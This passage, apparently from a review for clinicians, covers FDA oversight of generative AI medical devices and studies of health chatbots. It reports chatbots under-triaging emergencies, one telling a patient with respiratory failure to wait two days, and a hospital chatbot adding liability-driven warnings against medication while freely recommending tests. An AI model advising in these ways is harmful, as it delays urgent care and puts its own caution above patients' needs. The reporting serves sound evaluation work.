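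A master file would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and the device maker would still have to provide evidence for its own product. The FDA concedes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". The proposal would also do little for clinicians, who could not read the file. Knowing that OpenAI had submitted one would not help a doctor decide whether to recommend ChatGPT.

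### TEMPO and the Utah prescriber

The FDA has begun testing a version of this trade in a pilot called TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), announced in December 2025. The agency chooses digital health products for chronic conditions and holds off enforcing some requirements, including authorisation, while their makers collect data from patients in ordinary care. *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices*, a September 2026 post by the health technology site Yesil Science, seems to describe the same pilot, and sums up the approach as letting medical AI "reach patients first and prove its safety later".

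A patient in TEMPO may get a promising product early, with closer supervision than any general assistant receives. But a company's place in the pilot means the FDA is willing to let it gather evidence. A clinician who hears that a product is "in an FDA programme" should ask whether the FDA has authorised it and what the data show so far.

Utah has set out a more concrete version for Nolla Health's AI, which prescribes acne treatments. Becker's Hospital Review described the plan in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For the next 400 patients, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and after that they check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin.

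On the FDA's grid, this software starts as an AI acting under supervision and moves towards one acting alone, while the possible harm stays fairly low. The state has decided in advance when supervision will loosen, but the FDA's paper has no such schedule. A few hundred patients are enough to reveal common mistakes, though not rare ones. A physician can check each decision in the pilot quickly because the AI does one job with a short list of possible outputs. A general assistant could not easily be supervised this way, since nobody could check ChatGPT's answers to everything the man might ask in a week.

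### The UpDoc clearance

On 23 December 2025 the FDA gave 510(k) clearance to a product from UpDoc that Innolitics describes as a language model function working under a clinician's supervision. Yet MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

This is probably because people differ over what counts as a generative AI device. On Innolitics' reading, the FDA cleared "conversation on the outside and a deterministic protocol on the inside". A deterministic protocol is a set of fixed rules that always gives the same result for the same input. For example, a language model might ask patients about their blood sugar in natural language, while a doctor's written rule sets the next insulin dose. One person could fairly call this a generative AI device, and another could say that the part making the medical decision is ordinary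 software. In August, MedTech Dive wrote that most, rather than all, of the more than 1,000 AI devices the FDA had authorised do not use generative AI, which is consistent with either view.

Such a design removes much, but not all, of the risk of an invented answer. If the software transcribed a spoken reading of 58 as 158, the rule could raise the insulin dose of someone whose blood sugar was already dangerously low.

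A company can now truthfully advertise an FDA-cleared product that patients talk to. A clinician should find out which of the product's decisions come from the language model and which come from fixed rules. The UpDoc clearance is not evidence for the free-form advice of a general assistant, where the model writes everything the patient reads.

### Comments and doubts about authority

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the comments came from patients, health care providers and device companies.

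Business groups broadly support the grid. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) endorses rating devices by how independently they act and how much harm an error could do. It also asks the FDA to leave out software that does not meet the legal definition of a device. That would benefit the foundation model companies the Chamber represents, because general assistants would keep their current regulatory status. Innolitics advised device makers who answer only one question to answer the one about monitoring after sale.

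Provider groups are more concerned with who is responsible for the product. They want the FDA to hold developers accountable for safety and performance because, they argue, developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Holding developers accountable would not settle a clinician's own liability. Before the paper came out, the AMA had called for oversight in proportion to risk.

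The FDA left open whether it has the legal power to do all this. Lenz thinks the tests before sale fit the FDA's existing processes, while the monitoring ideas may need new authority. Under the current quality rules, a maker must retest a released device when it changes the design. But a generative AI product can get worse without a design change, for instance because patients begin to use it differently.

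Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports a more basic objection from some lawyers, who question the agency's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. States license doctors, and the FDA reviews products. An examination modelled on medical training blurs that division, and Utah has already let an AI prescribe under state rules.

In early November 2026, Reuter reported that the FDA still planned to develop its policy. According to Covington, during the earlier wait for guidance on AI devices, the agency's policy emerged from its decisions on individual products. The next generative AI device the FDA authorises may therefore show what evidence it accepts well before any guidance does.

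## How well chatbots answer health questions, alone and with patients

The FDA has only proposed its tests, but companies and university researchers already test general assistants. Most of these tests grade what the chatbot writes. A few have people use the chatbot, and their results are much worse.

### How HealthBench scores a reply

For years the usual test of a medical model was a multiple-choice licensing exam. The leading models now get nearly all the answers right, and these exam questions are very different from a patient's because they come with possible answers to choose from.

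OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025 as a more realistic test. It worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create 5,000 conversations covering 26 specialties and 49 languages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model writes the next reply. The doctors also wrote 48,562 scoring criteria, each worth between 10 points for something essential and minus 10 for something dangerous.

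Another model, GPT-4.1, reads the reply and decides which criteria it meets. The score is the number of points earned divided by the most a reply could earn. Suppose the man on amlodipine writes that his ankles have swollen and asks whether to stop his tablets. Invented criteria for that message could work like this:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about breathlessness or warns him about it | +10 | Met | Not met |
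| Tells him to contact his doctor within days | +7 | Met | Met |
| Explains that amlodipine often causes swelling | +5 | Met | Met |
| Uses plain words | +3 | Not met | Met |
| Tells him to stop the tablets on his own | −8 | Not met | Met |
| Score | | 22/25 = 88% | 7/25 = 28% |

Reply B is easier to read, and he might well prefer it. The criteria catch a fault he would not notice, which is the main advantage of this method over asking users whether they liked the answer. Nigam Shah of Stanford, who works on a separate benchmark for tasks inside health systems, told Fierce Healthcare that grading against physician-written criteria is "a very good way to do such evaluations" (*OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*).

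The weak point is the grader, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that grades other OpenAI models. OpenAI found that it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. This is only partly reassuring, because physicians disagree in different directions, so their errors partly cancel out over thousands of replies, while a single grader can repeat the same mistake throughout.

The criteria also favour completeness, so a reply that mentions twelve relevant things will usually score higher than one that mentions only the three that matter most, even though a worried person may take in only the first few lines.

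### Scores in 2026

OpenAI followed HealthBench with HealthBench Professional, which tests the questions clinicians ask. About a third of its examples came from physicians who were deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses, and OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5, according to Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. Those choices push scores down, so the numbers are not the share of questions a model gets right. The scores from April 2026 appear in The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*:

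| Who or what wrote the reply | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians with unlimited time and web access | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

The top two rows show the same model in two products, which scored 11 points apart. A doctor who reads that "GPT-5.4 beat physicians by 15 points" and tells a patient to use ordinary ChatGPT is relying on the score of a product the patient can't access. The physicians' score of 43.7 also needs careful interpretation, because they wrote their replies without AI and without seeing the criteria, and a busy doctor's habit of answering in four sentences loses points on a test that rewards coverage.

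OpenAI built the HealthBench benchmark but misconfigured the tests for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It published the card on 3 September and corrected the HealthBench values 19 days later.

Artificial Analysis runs its own independent tests of the major models for its *Healthcare & Medical Index*, which leaves out HealthBench. In late October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points. However, only 35% of the index comes from health questions, while a quarter measures general office work and another 15% measures handling of customer support and business operations. The index is a sensible guide for a hospital choosing software to summarise records, but it was not designed to show which assistant gives patients the best health advice.

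Most patients who use a chatbot use a free model. In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, which free users get, performed about as well on the company's hardest health evaluations as its more expensive reasoning models. OpenAI also had one group of physicians write replies to representative health conversations and a second group compare these with the models' replies. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, the second group rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians and said that it missed fewer warning signs. This is good evidence that the free model writes strong answers to the conversations OpenAI picked, but OpenAI ran the comparison itself and did not publish the conversations or the size of the differences.

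### Memorised questions, changed wording and omissions

*First, do NOHARM*, by Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), shows how to check whether models have already been trained on a public benchmark's cases. The researchers published some of their cases, kept the rest private, and deliberately trained two models on the published ones. Both models became nearly perfect on the published cases but not on the private ones, so a model that had memorised the test would score much higher on the published cases. None of the models they were evaluating showed this gap. For any benchmark score, a clinician can ask whether the testers kept some cases private.

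Wu and colleagues tested models on 100 real messages in which a doctor had asked a specialist for advice. The messages kept their missing details and distractions, which makes them closer to practice than exam questions are. Specialists rated 4,249 things a doctor might do in response, from ordering a test to doing nothing, by how much each would help or harm. In a comparison updated with models from 2026, following the weakest system's advice carried a potential for severe harm in 24.6% of cases, compared with 2.9% for the best system and 37% for ignoring every case. The systems with the lowest rates were tools for clinicians that look up medical sources before they answer, and most patients do not use those.

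More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, where the advice left out something the patient needed but contained nothing dangerous. A doctor who judges a chatbot by skimming a few replies can easily miss these errors, because a missing question about breathlessness is harder to notice than a false statement.

Wu and colleagues also wrote ten variations of each case, changing details that should not have affected the advice. Every model did worse on them. Patients' descriptions of their own symptoms will differ from a benchmark's wording far more than these variations did.

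### The Oxford experiment

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a 2026 Nature Medicine paper by Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford, reports a randomised experiment that tested whether chatbots help people assess medical problems. Doctors wrote ten short scenarios, such as a young man who gets a severe headache after a night out, and agreed on what might be wrong and how urgently the person needed care. The 1,298 participants, all adults in the UK, had to work out both. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was often a search engine.

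When given the full scenario on their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The models alone were right about how urgently to seek care 56.3% of the time, compared with less than 44.2% for their users. The control group did at least as well as the chatbot users on both questions.

The researchers read the conversations to see why the figure fell from 95% to 35%. Some of the loss came at the start, when people left out details, so the model often answered an easier or vaguer question than the one in the scenario. The models also misread some messages and sometimes gave inconsistent advice. When two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, one was told it was an emergency and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

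More of the loss came at the end, when participants had to decide which of the model's suggestions to believe. The model mentioned a relevant condition in at least about two-thirds of conversations, but it usually mentioned others too, and many participants chose wrongly or forgot the relevant one. For a clinician, this is the most useful finding in the experiment, because a patient can come away with the wrong answer even when the transcript contains the right one.

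Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients did better than real people, and their results did not predict where real people went wrong. This counts against relying on simulated conversations, which are cheap and increasingly common.

There are two fair objections. First, the participants weren't ill. Someone with a real headache knows more about it than a written scenario can tell them and has more reason to read the answer carefully, although they may also be frightened or in pain. Second, all three models have long been superseded.

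### Would newer models close the gap?

Newer models could plausibly prevent some of the errors that occur when users leave out relevant details. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant is better than its predecessors at asking for missing context, and an assistant that asks "do you get breathless lying down?" no longer depends on the user to volunteer that symptom. It is harder to see how a better model would stop users from ignoring a correct suggestion.

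The best recent evidence on that point concerns doctors. Wu and colleagues gave 101 US physicians six cases each: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any tool they liked. The AI improved their plans, but the physicians often left out GPT-5.4's good suggestions, and their plans still scored below those of the leading models working alone. They exchanged fewer than two messages with it per case on average. Patients almost certainly drop correct advice too, since trained doctors did so with a 2026 model while reading carefully on a test.

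Patients may also find it hard to tell which chatbot gives better answers. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, the 2026 study of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, five physicians and ten laypeople rated replies to questions written in a patient's style. The physicians found clear differences among the three and rated ChatGPT highest on accuracy and urgency, while the laypeople liked all three about equally. The ChatGPT replies that physicians rated more accurate and complete were harder for laypeople to understand. Ten lay raters, mostly young and mostly European, can't settle the matter, but a survey of patient satisfaction would have missed the differences the physicians found.

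The newest results are middling even on explaining things to patients. *DischargeBench* (2026) tested how well models teach a simulated patient what to do after leaving hospital. GPT-5.5 did best, covering about 70% of the topics on a weighted checklist. The simulated patient it taught then scored 72% on questions about what it had learned. The testers had removed the clinical notes from the simulated patient's memory, so it could only have learned the answers from the conversation. The Oxford results suggest that a real patient would score lower. Unlike the program, someone just home from hospital may be tired and miss part of what the chatbot writes. Versions of a model adapted for medicine did no better in the benchmark than general ones.

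### Emergencies in ChatGPT's health section

A wrong answer about how urgently a patient needs care is the one most likely to cause harm, and urgency was also the harder question for the models in the Oxford study. Within weeks of OpenAI announcing ChatGPT's health section, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine tested how well it judged urgency. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls their paper, published in Nature Medicine in February, the first independent safety evaluation of the product.

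TechBriefly's *ChatGPT Health fails to triage 52% of true emergencies* (2026) describes a test in which researchers wrote 60 scenarios across 21 specialties, from minor complaints to emergencies. Three physicians set the correct urgency of each, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. The researchers ran every scenario in 16 versions, for a total of 960 conversations, changing the patient's race or gender, adding obstacles such as a lack of insurance, or altering the social situation.

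ChatGPT's health section under-triaged 52% of the emergencies. It handled textbook cases such as stroke and severe allergic reactions well, but did badly when the danger was less obvious. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* reported that it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis (a life-threatening complication of diabetes) or impending respiratory failure to get checked within 24 to 48 hours. In one case of early respiratory failure, its explanation described the danger correctly, but it still advised the patient to wait.

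It also overestimated urgency, sending about 65% of the non-urgent cases to a doctor, according to Digital Health Insights. Together, the errors suggest that it tends to advise seeing someone in the next day or two in nearly every case. That advice seems prudent but is dangerous for the few people who need an ambulance.

A chatbot would probably do better with the man's chest tightness and aching left arm, a textbook emergency, than with his swollen ankles. The swelling, together with the breathlessness at night that he mentions in passing, is the subtler sort of case that the health section got wrong.

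Because 16 versions of one scenario are not 16 separate patients, the 52% figure rests on the emergencies among 60 cases, and a different choice of emergencies would have given a different figure. Like any audit result, it doesn't measure the share of real cases that go wrong, but it does show that the product could miss serious emergencies in early 2026.

OpenAI has since replaced the model that free users get. In its June post, it claimed improvement in recognising when someone may need urgent care, and its physician panel agreed. OpenAI did not discuss the Mount Sinai test in the post or report rerunning its 60 scenarios, which would have been the simplest way to show that the problem had gone. It also reported that the rate of health replies with a flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months, but it gave no starting rate, so the fall could be from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%.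 Monitoring for factual errors could also miss a reply that tells someone with respiratory failure to wait two days, because such a reply may not contain any.

### Google's study in a Boston clinic

All of these tests used invented patients or other doctors' cases. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center with real patients, 100 adults who had booked urgent appointments at a primary care practice between April and November 2025. Up to five days before the appointment, each had a text conversation with AMIE, a system built on Google's Gemini 2.5 models. AMIE asked about the problem, summarized it for the patient to correct, and offered possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary before the visit.

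AMIE leads the conversation through set stages, while a general assistant mostly waits for the next message. This design addresses the loss of information at the start of the conversation that Bean and colleagues found. It also means the results apply to AMIE and not to the Gemini app on a patient's phone.

A physician watched every conversation live over a video call, with instructions to stop it if the patient seemed at risk, became distressed by the AI, might come to clinical harm or asked to end it. No one had to stop a conversation. The supervisor spoke up three times: to rule out an emergency by asking more about symptoms, to explain when to seek emergency care, and to correct AMIE when it described a past operation as upcoming. After each conversation, the supervisor also spoke briefly with the patient and corrected any mistakes. The study shows that AMIE is safe enough to keep testing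 under a physician's supervision. It can't show what would have happened without supervision, which matters because two of the supervisor's three remarks concerned emergencies.

Clinic staff had already decided that none of the patients needed emergency care, so AMIE never had to judge whether someone did, the decision that ChatGPT's health section got wrong. The researchers also excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints. The participants were volunteers with a laptop or desktop computer and an account on the clinic's patient portal, and they were younger than the practice's usual urgent patients. A hundred conversations would probably miss a failure that happens once in several hundred.

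The researchers assessed AMIE's diagnoses for the 98 patients who went on to see their doctor. Three physicians reviewed each patient's records eight weeks later and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE, which could not examine patients or read their records, had included that diagnosis in its list in 88 cases (90%) and ranked it first in 55 (56%). However, in 52 cases the final diagnosis was presumptive. No test had confirmed it, and it came from a doctor who had usually been sent AMIE's list in advance, so the diagnosis was not wholly independent of the list. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in those 52 cases, though the difference could easily be chance.

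Eight physicians, all from the research team, compared AMIE's plans for tests and treatment with the real doctors' plans without knowing which was which. They rated the two about equally for safety and appropriateness, but rated the doctors' plans better on practicality (p = 0.003) and cost (p = 0.004). Brodeur and colleagues suggest that AMIE proposed more investigation because it had no examination or record and so kept more possibilities open. Nobody acted on AMIE's plans, which the team logged only for research. If a patient brings a similar plan from a general assistant to an appointment, the doctor may spend the appointment explaining why some of the tests aren't needed.

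Patients' attitudes to AI improved after the conversation, and the change lasted through the doctor's visit. Doctors who had read the transcript found it helpful in three-quarters of their surveys. But the study had no comparison group of patients who prepared with a leaflet or a nurse's call, so it can't show that visits went better because of AMIE. Doctors returned surveys for only 61% of the visits, and in about a quarter of those they hadn't had time to read the transcript. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study. Google has since begun a nationwide randomised study with the telehealth company Included Health, according to Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. A randomised study can supply the missing comparison.

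### Judging a paper with CHART

Clinicians will mostly learn of this research from headlines. In June 2026, Houston (2026) reported in the Irish Times article *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* that a fifth of the answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek in one test were "highly problematic". Whether this should worry a particular patient depends on which versions the researchers tested, what they asked and who judged the answers.

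The Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, or CHART, is a checklist of what such papers should report. The CHART Collaborative's *Reporting guideline for chatbot health advice studies* (2025) explains that its developers reviewed the existing studies, consulted 531 people from around the world and held consensus meetings of a 48-member panel. It has 12 items, which divide into 39 smaller ones. A busy clinician can get most of the value from a few of them:

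| What to look for in the paper | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact product, version and test dates | The Oxford experiment used models that nobody would choose now |
| The exact questions and who wrote them | Hard or misleading questions raise the failure rate |
| Whether each question began a new conversation | Earlier messages can change the answer |
| Who decided what was correct, and whether they knew which answer came from the AI | A grader who expects the chatbot to fail, or owns shares in it, may mark it differently |
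| How many separate cases there were | 960 replies can come from 60 cases |
| Funding, conflicts of interest, protocol and data | Readers can see who paid, and check for changes of plan |

CHART covers only how studies are reported, so researchers can complete every item and still have asked the wrong question. It does make gaps visible. In one completed form, *Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*, the researchers entered "N/A" beside the item for a study protocol. Without a protocol, readers can't tell whether the researchers set their scoring rules before or after seeing the chatbot's replies.

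## Trials that could show patients benefit

Only randomised trials can show whether using a chatbot makes patients healthier. Researchers have run few with general assistants, and the best-known trial of a generative chatbot tested a product made for therapy.

### Therabot

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) used adverts on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half got Therabot, a chatbot the Dartmouth team had built, and the rest went on a waiting list. Users received a daily prompt to talk to it for four weeks, then kept access for another four weeks without prompts. Symptoms of all three conditions fell significantly more with Therabot than on the waiting list at both four and eight weeks. On average, users sent 260 messages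 and spent about six hours with the chatbot.

Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports an average 51% fall in depressive symptoms among Therabot users, which is probably the figure a patient will quote. It measures change from where users started, so it includes any improvement they would have made on the waiting list. Even the difference between the Therabot and waiting-list groups may be partly due to six hours of friendly attention.

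How much it matters whether therapy or attention caused the improvement depends on what else the patient could get. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Nicholas Jacobson, one of the researchers, estimates that there are 1,600 US patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. The distinction hardly matters for a patient who would otherwise get nothing, but it matters to a doctor who could offer a self-help book or a regular call from a nurse instead. Heinz and colleagues want the next trial to use an active control and to compare Therabot with the same amount of in-person therapy.

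Staff monitoring the trial also stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as users expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected the chatbot 13 times for inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Together, that is about one intervention for every four people who had the chatbot, though several may have involved the same person.

The result does not carry over to ChatGPT, partly because of this supervision and partly because the Dartmouth team wrote Therabot's training material from current good practice in psychotherapy. A patient who uses ChatGPT on a doctor's suggestion might do as well or better, but we cannot tell from this trial.

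### ChatGPT for low mood

In a small trial of 147 adults, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, compared ChatGPT with ChatMind, a therapy app, and with no intervention. For three weeks, the ChatGPT group talked to the chatbot three times a week for at least ten minutes about whatever was bothering them, as if it were a therapy chatbot. Most of these conversations used GPT-4o.

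Scores on a 27-point depression questionnaire fell by 2.5 points more with ChatGPT than with no intervention, an effect size of 0.44. ChatMind's effect size was nearly the same, at 0.47. This is the most direct evidence for suggesting ChatGPT to someone like the man with low mood, and the benefit seems to compare well with the two-point benefit that Otsuka found for Rejoyn over a sham.

This result is much weaker than it looks, though. Researchers usually consider a change on this questionnaire meaningful only if it is at least about 3.3 points. A second depression scale, an anxiety scale and a well-being scale showed no significant benefit. Kuta and colleagues had not planned in advance to compare ChatGPT with no intervention, and they did not adjust the comparison for the number of outcomes. A common adjustment for four outcomes would have required a p-value below 0.0125, but the one significant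 result had a p-value of 0.02. Only 36 of the 60 people in the ChatGPT group returned the final survey.

Participants knew which group they were in, and those who liked the idea of AI were more likely to stay to the end. But nobody had an obvious motive to favor ChatGPT. The researchers recruited partly through a well-being app from ChatMind's parent company, which would presumably have preferred ChatMind to do better.

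Two larger trials had less encouraging results. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 UK adults to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about either their hobbies or a problem with their health, career or relationships. Those who discussed a problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards. Two to three weeks later, their well-being was no better than the hobby group's.

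One conversation is a small dose, and a sample of the general population includes many people with little to improve. The control group also used a chatbot, so talking to one could still be better than nothing. The result suggests that GPT-4o's advice added little to the effect of a pleasant chat.

Three-quarters of the people who discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, as did 62% of those with the most severe problems. These figures are somewhat unreliable, since 60% of the hobby group also reported following advice, but a clinician should assume that patients will act on much of what they read.

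In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or politics. They adjusted the model's internal calculations to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very friendly. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

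Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve mental or social health. People who talked about personal matters ended slightly worse off than those who talked about politics, and they relied on the chatbot more each week. Users initially rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had fallen to four points. A patient who tells a doctor after a week that the chatbot is comforting may feel differently after a month.

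### Choosing a comparator

These trials' results differ partly because the researchers compared the chatbots with different things. Druart, Faria and colleagues (2026) warn in *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials* that comparing a highly engaging chatbot with something dull, such as a short leaflet, can inflate the apparent benefit. Ideally, trials would compare the chatbot with an equally engaging sham, like the control game in the EndeavorRx trial. Druart's team plans to review how often chatbot trials do this but has not yet reported results.

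| What the other group gets | What a better result with the chatbot would show |
|---|---|
| No other group | Users improved, possibly for unrelated reasons |
| Waiting list or nothing | The chatbot is better than no help, perhaps because of attention or hope |
| Book, leaflet or web search | It is better than information the patient could already get |
| Chat about something else | Its advice or therapy adds something to the conversation |
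| Usual care or time with a clinician | It is better than what the clinic already offers |

The largest effect sizes tend to come from studies in the first row. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, an uncontrolled study of Ash, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported an effect size of 0.93 on depression, twice what Kuta and colleagues found for ChatGPT. Yet Hull's team classed 57% of users as not responding.

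High blood pressure is a clear example because it is measured with a cuff, and hope affects the reading less than it affects answers to a mood questionnaire. *Effectiveness of chatbot interventions in individuals for hypertension management* reviews nine studies, five of which reported blood pressure. In the trial of an app called KENPO, users' average systolic pressure fell from 138 to 135, a statistically significant improvement, but the comparison group did about as well, so the app made no detectable difference. Patients in one programme were 16% more likely than those receiving usual care to have controlled blood pressure after a year.

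A comparison with a clinician is a harder test for a chatbot. *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Powered Chatbot for Pre-CT Informed Consent* describes a trial in which 86 patients learned about their CT scan from either a chatbot or a doctor. Both groups reported understanding the information equally well, and patients who had used the chatbot needed a shorter consultation afterwards (two minutes instead of just over three). But the doctor was better at relieving patients' worries, scoring 8.3 out of 10 against the chatbot's 6.5. A trial comparing the chatbot with a leaflet might have missed this weakness.

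### Chronic illness and visit preparation

Trials in chronic illness are few and small, and most test a chatbot that the researchers adapted for one disease. *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs* (Hwang and Lee, 2026) tested two chatbots built from GPT-4o for people on dialysis in South Korea. Both retrieved information from the same medical material, but only one also had access to the patient's clinical details. Patients used one of the chatbots or received standard care for four weeks. The 42 who finished the trial then rated how much information they still needed about their medication, diet and test results.

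Patients who used the personalised chatbot needed less information about drugs and diet than those who used the general one. The personalised chatbot did not differ significantly from standard care on either measure, and the effect sizes suggest the general one did no better than standard care. With only 14 people in each group, this is weak evidence that a chatbot without the patient's details may add little, which would favour the health sections that connect to medical records. Nobody measured whether the patients ate better or stayed healthier.

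Preparing for an appointment is a low-risk task, and a fairly large trial has studied it. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested two setups of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in the Google Health app. One took users through fixed steps, asking about the visit, explaining what to expect and drawing up questions for the clinician. The other had only brief instructions to stay on health topics and avoid giving medical advice, so it was closer to a general assistant.

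With the structured version, 74% felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57% with the plain one. Doctors who did not know the study's design reviewed a sample of the conversations. They rated more than 90% of those in each group as safe and found the structured version's preparation more complete. A clinician could reasonably conclude that giving patients step-by-step instructions for using an assistant is better than just telling them to use one.

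Tan and colleagues randomised 5,960 people between two versions of a chatbot, and 802 had a qualifying conversation. Because every participant had a chatbot, the trial cannot show that either version is better than pen and paper. Only 59 reports came from people who had since seen a clinician, and the two groups hardly differed in these reports. In one group 72% had raised the topics they had prepared, compared with 69% in the other. Patients' ratings were also unrelated to the doctors' ratings of the same conversations. Feeling prepared is not evidence that the visit went better.

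### Fewer prescriptions, more tests

An experiment in a public hospital in Sichuan did include patients without a chatbot, and it used hospital records to track what happened to patients. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomised 12,498 online bookings in June and July 2025. Half of the patients received a link to a chatbot and a message encouraging them to use it before the visit. The chatbot ran on a widely used type of general model adapted for health care.

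Patients with the link were 4.6 percentage points less likely to leave with a prescription, from a baseline of 87%, and 2.7 points more likely to have a diagnostic test, from a baseline of 23%. Total spending didn't change. In a survey after the visit, patients with the link were less satisfied and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice, but only 13% of patients answered, so these results are shaky. Doctors thought the patients who had used AI described their symptoms more clearly but complied less.

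The conversations help explain the results. Patients mentioned medication in 11% of their messages, but the chatbot mentioned it in 59% of its replies, usually with a warning. When it mentioned tests, it recommended them without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this difference to developers' fear of liability, since a company is more likely to face a claim over a harmful drug than over an unnecessary scan. They gave the same opening messages to six other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and all showed the same imbalance, though some were much less cautious about drugs than others.

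It is unclear whether the patients were better off. Doctors in China often prescribe too many antibiotics, so fewer prescriptions may be an improvement, but some patients may have missed a drug they needed. Patients with the link were slightly less likely to return within two weeks, which could mean they had recovered or had lost confidence in the hospital. A doctor who recommends an assistant for preparing questions should expect some patients to arrive more wary of medication and more eager for tests.

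### Who takes part, who watches and who pays

Researchers often exclude the patients who most need an answer. Kuta and colleagues left out anyone in psychiatric treatment, and Tan and colleagues left out pregnant women and people with known mental health disorders. These are sensible precautions, but they mean a good result provides little evidence about a depressed patient on medication. The man with low mood, who has no diagnosis, could have joined either trial. Older people, who make up much of an ordinary clinic's list, were also more likely to drop out of the ChatGPT trial.

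Participants may also have protection that patients lack. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, a second program checked every reply and replaced any that it judged harmful before the participant saw it. Without this check, 22 of the 2,302 people would have received at least one potentially harmful reply. Participants in the ChatGPT trial had only ChatGPT's own protection, as a patient at home would. Researchers can measure how much supervision matters by comparing groups with and without it. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a hospital trial in which one group of patients used a chatbot alone, another used it with help from staff, and a third did not use it.

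Alphabet paid for the visit preparation trial, and all of its authors work at Google. That is no reason to disbelieve the numbers, but Google chose to compare two versions of Gemini, and a sceptical funder would probably have also tested a paper checklist.

### How many patients a trial needs

Small trials miss real benefits and sometimes produce impressive ones by luck. For a trial with two equal groups and an average score as its outcome, researchers can estimate the number of patients from the effect size, d:

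patients per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

A trial comparing two equal groups needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² patients in each group, where d is the expected difference between the groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the product does nothing, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The numerator is 15.68, so for an effect of 0.3 each group needs 15.68 / 0.09, or about 175 patients. Halving the effect size quadruples that number because the effect size is squared.

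| Effect size to detect | Patients per group | A result of about this size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 54 | Personalised dialysis chatbot against standard care, for diet information |
| 0.44 | 81 | ChatGPT against no intervention, for depression |
| 0.3 | 175 | EndeavorRx against another game, for attention scores |
| 0.16 | 613 | Woebot against a waiting list, for depression in new mothers |

Kuta and colleagues calculated that 16 people per group would be enough to detect an effect of 1.24, which is far larger than most treatments for depression achieve. They recruited more than that, but with 36 and 28 people left at the end, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.7 or larger. It was therefore too small to show whether ChatMind was somewhat better than ChatGPT.

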